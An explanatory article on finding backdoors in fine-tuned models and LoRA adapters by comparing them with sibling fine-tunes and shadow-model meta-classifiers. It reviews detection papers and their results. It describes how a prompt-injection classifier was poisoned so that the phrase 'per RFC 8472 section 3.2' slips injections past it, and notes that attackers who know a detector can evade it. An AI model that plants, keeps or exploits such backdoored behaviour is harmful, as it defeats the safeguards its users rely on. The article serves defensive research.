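# Finding backdoored fine-tunes by comparing them with sibling models

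## Why compare a fine-tuned model with its siblings?

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a pattern in an image. Without it, the model behaves normally. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want.

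Few people who use language models train one from scratch. They take a base model, a general-purpose model with published weights (the numbers that determine what the model computes), and train it a little further on examples of the task they care about. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the resulting model is a fine-tune. Fine-tunes of the same base model are siblings, even if unrelated people made them. To check whether one of them, the suspect, has a backdoor, an investigator can use its siblings to learn what an ordinary fine-tune looks like and then see whether the suspect differs.

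Such comparisons are needed because people share models freely. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main hub for sharing models. The five malicious ones in that scan carried malware or tampered chat templates (the wrapper that formats a user's message before the model receives it), not backdoored weights, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common backdoors are.

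### A poisoned prompt filter

Suppose a developer wants to protect her chatbot from prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions to the model inside innocent-looking text. She downloads a small classifier that labels each incoming prompt INJECTION or BENIGN. It works well, except that it labels any prompt beginning "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as BENIGN, so anyone who knows the phrase can get any prompt past the filter. (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.)

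Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, built this classifier from Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small open model. The clean training set had 546 prompts. To poison it, Lelle copied 25 of the injection prompts, put the phrase in front of each copy, changed the label to BENIGN and added the copies to the set.

The file that the developer downloads is a LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation. Full fine-tuning alters the base model's weights directly. LoRA leaves them frozen and trains a small addition to them, which people can share as a separate file. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, write the computation in one adapted layer as

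y = W₀x + BAx

where x is the layer's input, W₀ is the base model's frozen weight matrix, and B and A are two thin matrices that fine-tuning adjusts. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The number r is the adapter's rank. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, W₀ has 16.8 million entries and the adapter 131,072, under one per cent as many. Rank, learning rate, number of passes through the data and similar settings make up the recipe of a fine-tune.

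The weight delta, ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base), is everything that fine-tuning changed in the base model's weights. The developer has to compute it herself after full fine-tuning, but for an adapter she already has it as BA. She can't learn much from ΔW alone about whether the suspect has a backdoor, because the same numbers contain both the changes that serve the advertised task and any that serve a trigger.

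### Why ordinary testing misses the phrase

She would naturally test the classifier on prompts whose correct labels she knows. Lelle did this with 116 test prompts, 60 of them injections, and then repeated the 60 injections with the trigger in front. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, which here means labeling an injection BENIGN.

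| Poisoned examples in training | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Injections caught, no trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.957 | 0.917 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.017 |
| 25 | 0.957 | 0.917 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.948 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

The adapter with 25 poisoned examples matches the clean one to three decimals on every metric the developer would think to check. When the phrase is present, it lets through all 60 injections, while the clean adapter lets through one. The table also shows that poisoned data does not always create a working backdoor, since ten poisoned examples had no effect. Between 10 and 25 examples, the attack success rate rose gradually. Averaged over three training runs, it was 0.31 with 15 poisoned examples, 0.73 with 20 and 0.94 with 24.

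A tester has little chance of guessing an exact trigger phrase. The model in Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the word pieces in which a language model reads text. One of Khilar's triggers, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, and there are nearly six billion billion sequences of that length. Trying broad categories of phrase takes fewer attempts, but it works only by luck. The backdoor in Lelle's adapter with 50 poisoned examples activated 96% of the time on other RFC citations, but only 17% of the time on citations of the same form to other technical standards. A tester who tried ISO and NIST references but not RFCs would at most notice something odd.

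The problem is older than language models. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) describes a road-sign classifier that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a certain sticker is on it, and concludes that testing on clean data is insufficient.

### The missing control

Lelle's table shows the comparison everybody would like to make, between adapters trained on the same data with the same recipe, one with the poison and one without. Lelle could make it because Lelle trained both adapters. The developer has the adapter's weights, the base model and a description of the task. She does not have the training data and cannot verify who trained the adapter or how. The adapter's page on the hub may state a recipe, but the attacker wrote the page. Organisations that buy models from vendors or build on open-source ones are in much the same position, according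 to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's research programme on trojans.

Even someone who knew a model's training data and recipe could not retrain an exact copy, so they would need to compare the model with a range of clean ones. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) considers a consumer-protection authority that orders an image classifier from a training service, supplies the data and recipe, and then checks the result for a backdoor. The paper assumes that the service cannot reproduce a training run exactly, because parallel computation and numerical error vary between runs, and that a dishonest service could use this variation to explain away differences caused by a backdoor. The authority therefore trains a small pool of clean models, each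 with a different random start and data order, and measures the suspect's median distance from them. It also trains some poisoned models to decide what distance should count as suspicious. For a downloaded adapter, siblings are the closest substitute for such a pool.

### What the base model can and cannot show

The developer always has one clean relative of the fine-tune, the base model. But every fine-tune differs from its base by design. A large ΔW, or a change in how the model handles some word, therefore shows that training happened but not whether the change is unusual.

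In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted several backdoors in fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B. They then applied methods that compare a suspect model with its base and return a ranked list of tokens, hoping the list would name the backdoor. For each backdoor, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent successes were not evidence of a backdoor. One method ranked the trigger first or second in the whole vocabulary for some of the backdoors, but it ranked the trigger just as high for the controls. The model had learned to recognize a phrase that recurred in its training data, which would have happened without a backdoor. The other apparent success was a set of refusal words that had seemed to reveal a LoRA backdoor.

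Khilar measured how much of a fine-tune's difference from its base model is shared with other fine-tunes. For two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight delta acts on it. The two rankings correlated at +0.78, where +1 would mean perfect agreement, so most of what the raw measurement picks up comes from the base model and would appear in any fine-tune of it.

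Khilar's remedy is to compute the same quantity for about five clean siblings and to restate the suspect's value as an outlier score, its distance from the siblings' average in units of their spread:

outlier score = (suspect's value − siblings' mean) / siblings' standard deviation

Suppose, for example, that the token "the" has a value of 20 in the suspect model and the token "ledger" has a value of 9. If the siblings average 19 for "the" with a standard deviation of 2, and 6 for "ledger" with a standard deviation of 1, the outlier scores are 0.5 and 3, so "ledger" is more suspicious despite its lower raw value. When the actual trigger was "Quartz ledger:", Khilar's method ranked "ledger" first among all 49,152 tokens, but it recovered nothing without the sibling correction. The models were small, though, with at most about a billion weights, and the task was an artificial one about capital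 cities.

### Labelled siblings and clean siblings

Defenders use siblings in two ways, which differ in what they must have in hand beforehand.

In the labelled use, the defender has a collection of models and knows which are clean and which are backdoored. She uses them to train a meta-classifier, which takes a whole model as input and outputs "clean" or "backdoored". In practice the input is a summary of the model, such as its answers to a fixed set of questions or a few statistics of its weight delta. Since nobody publishes backdoored models labelled as such, the defender usually has to train them herself. A model trained for this purpose, clean or backdoored, is called a shadow model. The collection can be large. For example, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calibrated on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each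 base model.

In the clean-only use, the defender gives the suspect an outlier score against a clean reference set, made up of siblings she believes are free of backdoors. She needs no example of a backdoor. Khilar's method works this way.

A meta-classifier trained on labelled models can learn that some differences between models are harmless and others are not. An outlier score treats every difference alike, so an unusual task or training recipe may look as alarming as a trigger. However, the defender's shadow models contain only the attacks she thought of. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, regard this as the central difficulty in practice, because a defender may not know which attack she faces, which task it targets or whether any labelled examples of it exist. Using only clean models as references avoids this problem, but it depends on those models really being clean.

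Both uses also assume that a backdoor causes some difference beyond the ordinary variation among fine-tunes. Khilar reviews cryptographic work in which an attacker who constructs the weights directly can, for certain kinds of network, hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Comparison with siblings is most likely to work against the more ordinary attacker, who trains on poisoned data and uses whatever weights result.

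### Scoring the detectors

Either way, the defender gets one score per model and has to choose the threshold for flagging a model. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models flagged at a given threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

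Suppose five clean models score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.6, and four backdoored models score 1.1, 2.9, 3.3 and 4.0. With a threshold of 2.0, the detector catches three of the four backdoored models and flags one of the five clean models, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 2.7 removes the false positive and still catches three backdoored models. The AUC is the fraction of pairs, each with one backdoored and one clean model, in which the backdoored model scores higher. That is true of 18 of the 20 pairs (the backdoored model at 1.1 scores below the clean models at 1.4 and 2.6), so the AUC is 0.90.

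A detector with a high AUC can still perform badly in use, because the person screening has to set a threshold without knowing the labels. It is also hard to estimate the false-positive rate from a small clean set. Lelle tested a detector that tries a set of phrases on each adapter. With no RFC citation among the phrases, it had an AUC of about 0.92 and caught 25 or 26 of 30 poisoned adapters, depending on the statistic, with no false positives. But there were only four clean adapters, and a detector that wrongly flags half of all clean models would still flag none of the four one time in sixteen. On a hub, the false-positive rate matters most. At a rate of 1%, a scan of every repository in Düzgün's count would flag about 32,700 clean models.

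Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, tried both uses of siblings on the same problems. Their labelled version averaged an AUC above 0.97 across images, speech, electricity-meter readings and film reviews. The clean-only version matched it on one electricity task, with an AUC of 0.9998, but did no better than guessing on the film reviews and one handwritten-digit task. They did not explain why its results varied so much.

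### A short history

In February 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to build and test backdoor detectors. It began in 2020 and expanded to include backdoor removal in 2022. Kolouri and colleagues published their work in June 2019 and Xu and colleagues in October, both on models far smaller than today's. Adapters became a separate subject of study with Sun and colleagues, who released a benchmark of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters in November 2024 and trained a meta-classifier on it. Most of the work on screening adapters dates from 2026. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues published in February and Lelle in May, and in August Pitzalis and colleagues studied how well such classifiers handle attacks missing from their training. Khilar's clean-only method for full fine-tunes followed in November.

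## How can a detector learn from the answers many models give?

Someone who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't test for the backdoor directly. But with many models already labeled as backdoored or clean, she can search for inputs that the two groups answer differently. These inputs don't have to contain a real trigger. The two detectors published in 2019 work this way. Each is a meta-classifier that receives a suspect model's answers to ten or fewer fixed inputs, and the training procedure chooses the inputs along with the classifier. Both detectors are now dated, but later ones have kept much of their design.

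### Litmus patterns for image classifiers

Kolouri and colleagues studied image classifiers. Given an image, such a network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Their test inputs, which they call Universal Litmus Patterns, are images of the right size for the network that need not show anything recognizable. To make them, Kolouri and colleagues start from N networks, f₁ to f_N, each with a label c that is 1 if the network has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. Training then repeats four steps:

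1. Feed the M patterns, z₁ to z_M, to a network and record its logits. With K classes, this gives K × M numbers.
2. Join the numbers into one vector and pass it to a small classifier h, which computes the probability that the network has a backdoor.
3. Compare that probability with the label c.
4. Adjust both the classifier's weights and the pixels of the patterns to shrink the error. The networks themselves stay as they are.

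In one formula, the procedure looks for the patterns z and the classifier h that minimize

Σₙ L(h(g(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M))), cₙ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ)

L is the penalty for a wrong probability, and g is the operation that joins the logits. R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second sum discourages patterns that look like static. λ sets the strength of this effect. Step 4 works because every operation between a pixel and the penalty is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how the penalty would change if one pixel of one pattern became slightly brighter.

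Suppose a road-sign network has three classes and the detector uses a single pattern. Clean networks respond to it with logits of about 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9. A network with a backdoor towards the third class responds with 0.9, 0.7 and 3.1, and one with a backdoor towards the first class responds with 2.8, 0.9 and 0.7. A classifier that adds the three logits and flags totals above 3.5 separates the two groups, even though the detector never shows either backdoored network its trigger. Kolouri and colleagues suggest why such patterns exist. A poisoned network has learned to treat the trigger as a key feature of the target class, almost wherever it appears in the image. A pattern optimized over hundreds of poisoned networks becomes a collage of many possible triggers, and some part is likely to resemble the suspect network's trigger.

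They tested this on four standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). For each collection, they trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks per architecture, half of them with a backdoor. Every backdoor made the network assign images of one class to another when a small patch was present. They used ten patch designs in the networks for training the detector and ten others in the networks for testing it, so none of the test triggers appeared in the detector's training.

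One baseline kept the pipeline but replaced the optimized patterns with random images. The other was a simplified form of Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for a small patch that can push images from one class into another and treats success as a sign of a backdoor. The table gives the AUC of each method. For random images, this is the best of the results with one, five and ten images.

| Dataset (network type) | Networks trained | Random images | Neural Cleanse, simplified | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
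|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (VGG-like) | 1,800 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR10 (VGG-like) | 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB (VGG-like) | 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB (ResNet-like) | 2,000 | 0.58 | not run | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (ResNet-like) | 2,000 | 0.61 | not run | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

A single random image already gives 0.94 on the digits, so they are too easy to prove much. On the other three collections, random images do little better than guessing, so nearly all of the signal comes from the optimization. Five patterns work about as well as ten.

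The main tests used heavy poisoning, with at least half as many poisoned images as clean ones. When Kolouri and colleagues lowered this ratio on the digits in stages to 1%, five patterns still scored above 0.95, while random images fell to about 0.60. Trigger size mattered more. Patterns optimized against 7×7-pixel patches on the traffic signs scored 0.83 against 5×5 patches, and the reverse gave 0.80.

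Checking one traffic-sign network took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 30 minutes for the Neural Cleanse baseline. That comparison excludes the time needed to train thousands of networks in advance. The patterns also worked on networks of different depth and width, but somewhat less well when the suspect belonged to another architecture family. They did not protect against an attacker who had both the patterns and the classifier, because that attacker could train a poisoned network to pass the check.

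### Shadow models and random attacks

Kolouri and colleagues built their labelled collection using attacks of the same general kind as those they meant to catch. Xu and colleagues focused more on a defender who doesn't know the attack and has little data. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), assumes that the defender can only send inputs to the suspect model and read the class probabilities it returns. In their experiments, the attacker trained on half of the original training set, and the defender had a separate 2% of that set.

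The defender uses that 2% to train 2,048 clean shadow models that differ only in their random start, and 2,048 backdoored ones. She trains another 256 of each kind for validation. On CIFAR10 the clean shadow models reached only 39% accuracy, against 61% for the models under inspection, but in these experiments the shadow models were good enough to show how a backdoor changes a network's answers. Training each one took about 12 seconds, so the 4,096 took around 14 hours. Checking a suspect model then took under three milliseconds.

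The backdoored shadow models need triggers, and any fixed choice would teach the meta-classifier about that choice only. Xu and colleagues therefore draw every attack at random from a broad family, a step they call jumbo learning. For each model they pick a mask m (where the trigger goes), a pattern t (what it looks like), a transparency α, a target label y_t and the share of training examples to poison, between 5% and 50%. A poisoned example is then

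x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x), with label y_t

Outside the mask, where m is 0, the input stays the same. Inside it, α sets how much of the input shows through the trigger. If a pixel has brightness 0.2 and the trigger value is 0.9, the pixel becomes 0.9 with α = 0, like an opaque sticker, 0.55 with α = 0.5, and 0.27 with α = 0.9. At α = 0.9, a mask that covers the whole image produces a faint overlay that a person might overlook. For sound recordings the mask is a stretch of time, and for text the trigger is a random phrase of one or two words. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), this choice of triggers is one of the main differences between MNTD and the litmus patterns, which learned from fixed square triggers.

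The rest resembles the litmus method. The defender sends k = 10 queries to each shadow model and joins the answers into one vector:

R(f) = [f(x₁) ‖ f(x₂) ‖ … ‖ f(x₁₀)]

A ten-class model's answers to the queries form a list of 100 numbers. A two-layer neural network converts the list into a score, and a higher score means a backdoor is more likely. The queries begin as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the classifier. Adjusting them requires access to the inner workings of the shadow models, which the defender has because she trained them. She needs only answers from the suspect model. Without tuned queries, the AUC fell by up to 30 percentage points.

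Text queries can't be tuned this way, because a word can't be changed by a small amount as a pixel's brightness can. Xu and colleagues instead tuned the queries as embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts its words. The defender then has to feed those numbers directly into the suspect model, which requires access to its first layer.

For each task, they tested the meta-classifier on 256 clean models and 256 backdoored ones per type of attack. In the table, "patch" means a trigger that replaces part of the input, and "blend" means a trigger mixed faintly into all of it. The last column is for the clean-only version.

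| Task | Attack | AUC, clean and backdoored shadow models | AUC, clean shadow models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | patch | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| | blend | 1.00 | 0.50 or less |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | patch | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| | blend | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Spoken commands | patch | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| | blend | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Electricity-meter readings | patch | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| | blend | 1.00 | 1.00 |
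| Film reviews | inserted phrase | 0.89 | 0.50 or less |

Another detector did better only on the film reviews, where Spectral Signature reached an AUC of 0.96. Spectral Signature needs the suspect model's training data, which someone downloading a model rarely has.

### Training on clean models alone

The clean-only version skips the jumbo step. It uses the same kind of queries and the same two-layer network, but training shows it only clean shadow models. The network gives model i a score sᵢ, and training chooses the network's weights θ, the queries and a threshold ρ to minimize

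½‖θ‖² + (1/ν) · average of max(0, ρ − sᵢ) − ρ

The last term rewards a high threshold, and the middle term penalizes each clean model that scores below it. The resulting threshold is just below the scores of most clean models, and a suspect that scores below it counts as foreign. The parameter ν controls how many clean models may score below the threshold.

The tuned queries hint at why the clean-only version did so poorly on the digits. When training included backdoored shadow models, the queries developed small local marks much like triggers, but in the clean-only version they came to look like digits. A backdoored network is designed to treat ordinary digits as a clean network does, so digit-like queries are poorly suited to telling the two apart. Clean-only training includes no backdoored models, so nothing pushes the queries towards the unusual inputs that reveal a backdoor. This can't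 be the full explanation, since the same training reached an AUC of 0.94 or more on the meter readings.

### Attacks outside the jumbo family

Xu and colleagues also tested the meta-classifier on several attacks outside the random family used in training. Five used large trigger shapes, including an apple, a heart and a watermark, which changed far more pixels than the small patches in training. On these, the meta-classifier had an AUC of 0.97 or higher for the digits and between 0.89 and 0.98 for the photographs. Every backdoor in training sent inputs to one target label, but another attack they tested moved every class on to the next, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 4 became a 5. The AUC was 0.99 or higher on all three tasks where this attack worked.

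They also tried two attacks that don't poison the original training set. In one, the attacker takes a finished model and retrains it on inputs reconstructed from the model itself. The meta-classifier had an AUC of 1.00 on the digits and 0.99 on the photographs. The other, called a latent attack, is closest to the case of a downloaded base model. The attacker publishes a model whose backdoor stays inactive until a user fine-tunes the model for her own task. After fine-tuning, the meta-classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on the digits and 0.93 on the photographs.

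Changing the defender's resources reduced detection performance more. For a task of telling cats from dogs, Xu and colleagues took six network architectures and tested each with a meta-classifier trained only on the other five. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, but they tested only 32 models per architecture. When the defender had scans of postal digits instead of MNIST data, the AUC stayed at 0.99 or above. When the defender had substitute photographs instead of CIFAR10 data, it was 0.83 for patch triggers and 0.94 for blended triggers.

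An attacker who knew the queries and the meta-classifier evaded the standard version every time. When the defender chose part of the system at random for each inspection, the AUC against such an attacker averaged about 0.89 over the nine tests, with a low of 0.76.

### When suspects train for longer

These figures come from suspect models that were all trained in the same way. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) reran MNTD from its published code and found that its results depend heavily on this.

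Qiu and colleagues first examined the threshold for calling a model backdoored. The published code used the median score of the models under test, which works if half of them have backdoors, but someone with a single downloaded model can't compute that median. Qiu and colleagues used the median score of the shadow models instead. On 256 clean and 256 backdoored models, each of ten meta-classifiers was then right between 50% and 53% of the time, because the test models' scores had shifted as a whole. For one digit classifier, the shadow models' median was −4.69 and the test models' median was 15.70, so nearly every test model looked backdoored. The AUC had not revealed this shift because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

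The ranking also depended on how the clean models were trained. The clean test models in the original code trained for four epochs, or passes through the data. When Qiu and colleagues trained them for eight and left the backdoored ones at four, the AUC on CIFAR10 patch attacks dropped from 0.96 to 0.50. Smaller batches and more data for the clean models also lowered it. All these changes make a clean model fit its task more completely and raise its score. Qiu and colleagues argue that the score mostly reflects how thoroughly a model has trained, and that backdoored models rank high because the trigger is easy to learn and they always learn it fully.

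In a last test, they trained 40 larger networks, half of them clean, until the networks stopped improving, as a real vendor would. The AUC was 0.43, which can't be distinguished from guessing with so few models. When they trained the clean networks for twice as many epochs, the AUC fell to 0.13, meaning the detector rated most clean networks as more suspicious than most backdoored ones.

That last test also used an architecture absent from the shadow models, so training length isn't the only possible cause. Giving clean and backdoored models different training recipes makes a test harder than giving them the same one, but a screener doesn't know the suspect's recipe, and an attacker can choose it. Qiu and colleagues reproduced the high AUC under the original settings, so Xu and colleagues' results hold for suspects trained with a common recipe that the defender had in effect fixed.

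Researchers nonetheless kept using shadow models. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) detects backdoors in image classifiers that can only be queried. The defender again trains clean and poisoned shadow models, learns an alteration of the input images for each, and passes the resulting outputs to a meta-classifier. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) criticize detectors of this type for relying on known attacks and for handling only fixed combinations of dataset, model and backdoor. The first criticism is somewhat unfair to MNTD, which did well on most attacks it had not seen. They compare their own method, which checks the weights in an image classifier's last layer, with seven other detectors, but not with MNTD or the litmus patterns.

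### Networks that share no base model

The clean shadow models in MNTD each start from their own random weights instead of a shared trained model, so their weights, unlike those of sibling fine-tunes, are useless for a direct comparison. In a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, for example, swapping units 17 and 301 along with their incoming and outgoing weights changes the weight matrix, but the network still computes exactly the same function. Two networks from different random starts will almost never arrange their units alike, so the weight in a given row and column of one has no counterpart in the same place in the other.

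Different models' answers can be compared directly, even when the models differ in the number or arrangement of their internal units. For example, the fourth output of every MNIST classifier is its score for the digit 3. This is why MNTD could classify models of one architecture after training on five others, and why Kolouri and colleagues could transfer their patterns from fixed to random architectures.

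This approach requires all the models to do the same task. A meta-classifier for digit models won't work on a speech model, because the queries don't fit and the ten outputs mean something else, so the defender has to train a new set of shadow models for each task. People usually fine-tune a base model for different tasks, so siblings tend to have comparable weights but incomparable answers, while the reverse is true of MNTD's shadow models.

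### Question lists for language models

For language models, the nearest counterpart to these detectors is the one in *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which has to handle the mismatch between tasks. The paper used 420 models from the TrojAI competition, half for training the detector and half for testing it. They covered three tasks (judging whether a film review is positive, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and marking names in a sentence) and were built on RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, three small language models from 2019 and 2020. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), the competition's language models started from standard pre-trained models, so they form families of siblings, unlike MNTD's shadow models.

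Lyu and colleagues took 62,599 five-word phrases from a corpus of printed books and, without tuning them, inserted each one into eight ordinary texts, once at the front and once at the rear. That makes about a million inputs per suspect model, compared with ten for MNTD. The list doesn't contain the exact triggers, but part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. On the film reviews, the backdoored models were right 97% of the time on unaltered texts, 2% with the full trigger and 20% with only two words of it.

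Only a few of the tens of thousands of phrases have an effect, so the evidence is in the extreme values. For every input, the detector records how strongly the model favours the correct answer. It summarizes the million or so values with a histogram and quantiles, with more quantiles near the two ends of the range. The summary is the same size for every task, so a single meta-classifier can learn from all three. Averaging the values instead gave an overall AUC of 0.59, because the many normal answers outweighed the few odd ones.

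With the full procedure, the AUC was 0.98 on the reviews, 0.93 on question answering and 0.86 on names. Separate detectors trained on one task each scored 0.92, 0.92 and 0.85, so training on models for other tasks helped a little. The list of phrases mattered more: with 24,267 two-word phrases the overall AUC was 0.81, against 0.94 with the longer list. Whether the detector would flag Lelle's poisoned prompt filter, which is triggered by a citation of an internet standard, would depend on whether some phrase in the list looked enough like such a citation. Lyu and colleagues also say that the detector can't handle triggers that consist of a writing style, because no inserted phrase imitates one.

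Other work on language models has mostly used weights. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, mention answers to queries as one possible input for a meta-classifier, but the one they test uses weight statistics. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the detector in the same terms. The published tests of the detector cover only models that choose a label or mark a span of text. A chat model can reply to a query in endlessly many ways, and a backdoor might change the content of a long answer without making any single label wrong.

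## Why does a shared base model make weights comparable?

Fine-tunes of one base model have their hidden units in the same order, so a detector can compare their weights directly, whereas networks with different random starts have theirs in unrelated orders.

### Two matrices, one function

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then passes on that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose unit 1 has incoming weights (2, −1) and outgoing weight 1, and unit 2 has incoming weights (0, 3) and outgoing weight 4. For the input (3, 1), unit 1 computes 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 and unit 2 computes 0·3 + 3·1 = 3, so the output is 1·5 + 4·3 = 17.

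If the two units swap places and each keeps its own weights, the output for (3, 1) is still 4·3 + 1·5 = 17, and the outputs for all other inputs stay the same too. But the rows of the weight matrix change from (2, −1) and (0, 3) to (0, 3) and (2, −1). Subtracting the new matrix from the old one gives 2, −4, −2 and 4, although the two networks behave identically. Averaging the two networks' weights makes every incoming weight 1 and both outgoing weights 2.5, which changes the output for (3, 1) to 20.

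This property is called permutation symmetry. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) cites a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen for it. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) states that a plain layered network with hidden layers of n₁, n₂, … units has at least n₁! × n₂! × … equivalent orderings of its units. Layers of three and four units give 6 × 24 = 144 orderings. For a single layer of 512 units, the number of orderings has 1,167 digits.

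### What fine-tunes inherit

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them in small steps. It doesn't reorder units, so unit 17 of every sibling comes from unit 17 of the base model.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured how close models stay when they start from the same weights. They trained image classifiers on several datasets, starting some from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and others from random weights. They measured the distance between two networks as the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights. On clip art, two fine-tunes were 178 apart and two networks trained from scratch were 822 apart. The difference was much smaller on chest X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255.

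They also tested networks at points along the straight line between two networks' weights. Performance stayed high between two fine-tunes but dropped between two networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. Sharing a random starting point is therefore not enough to keep two networks close.

A short period of shared training may be enough, however. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, trained two populations of 500 small image classifiers, each on 25 classes drawn at random from a pool of 50. In one population every network had its own random start, while in the other all of them started from a single network that had trained for one epoch on 25 different classes. A linear classifier then predicted from a network's weights which 25 classes it had learned. Its accuracy was 0.844 for the networks with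 a shared start and 0.502, no better than guessing, for the others. The experiment did not involve backdoors, but a backdoor detector faces a similar problem, since it also looks for traces of training examples in the weights.

A classifier trained on 350 models from one family had an accuracy of 0.844 on that family. Adding models from a second family to the training set lowered this to 0.752, and adding a third lowered it to 0.686. A defender with few siblings therefore can't make up for the shortage by adding fine-tunes of other base models, at least not with a classifier this simple. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) describes a more ambitious approach, which trains a single representation for arbitrary Hugging Face models on 171 billion weights.

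Large families are common. Among about 250,000 Hugging Face models with information about their pre-training, Horwitz and colleagues found 196 families of at least 100 models, which together contained over 70% of the total. If a suspect model's page names no base model, or the wrong one, its weights can be used to identify the right one. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) pooled 2,988 fine-tunes of three base models with the same architecture, and a standard clustering method sorted them all correctly by base model.

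### A linear classifier over weights

Todd Huster and colleagues built a simple detector on this basis, which they describe in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. It needs a labeled collection of clean and backdoored models with the same architecture, and it never runs any of them. It works as follows:

1. **Choose tensors.** A network stores its weights in separate arrays, or tensors, of very different sizes. A normalization layer may have 64 values and a table of token embeddings 20 million, so the large tensors could crowd out small but informative ones. The detector fits a classifier to each tensor alone, ranks the tensors by AUC on held-out models and keeps the best 25.
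2. **Choose weights.** Within those tensors, it treats every single weight as a detector of its own and computes the AUC. It keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
3. **Subtract the base model.** Each weight becomes the change that fine-tuning made to it.
4. **Normalize.** The detector divides each model's values by the standard deviation of the whole tensor they come from.
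5. **Fit a logistic regression.** This computes the probability of a backdoor as p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·d + b)), where d is the list of 1,000 values for a model, w is a list of 1,000 learned coefficients and b is a learned constant.

In step 2, a weight that is always lower in the backdoored models has an AUC of 0. It is as useful as a weight with an AUC of 1, because the logistic regression can give it a negative coefficient.

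With few models, this step also selects weights that separate clean from backdoored models by chance. With ten of each, a weight unrelated to backdoors has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating them perfectly, so 20 million such weights would produce about 200 perfect separators by luck. Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needs about 50 training models. With enough of them, it reached an AUC of 0.96 or more in four of the six TrojAI rounds they report.

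### Why subtract the base model?

Subtraction looks as though it should help by itself, but for a linear classifier it changes nothing in principle. If T is a model's list of weights and T₀ the base model's, then

w·T + b = w·(T − T₀) + (b + w·T₀)

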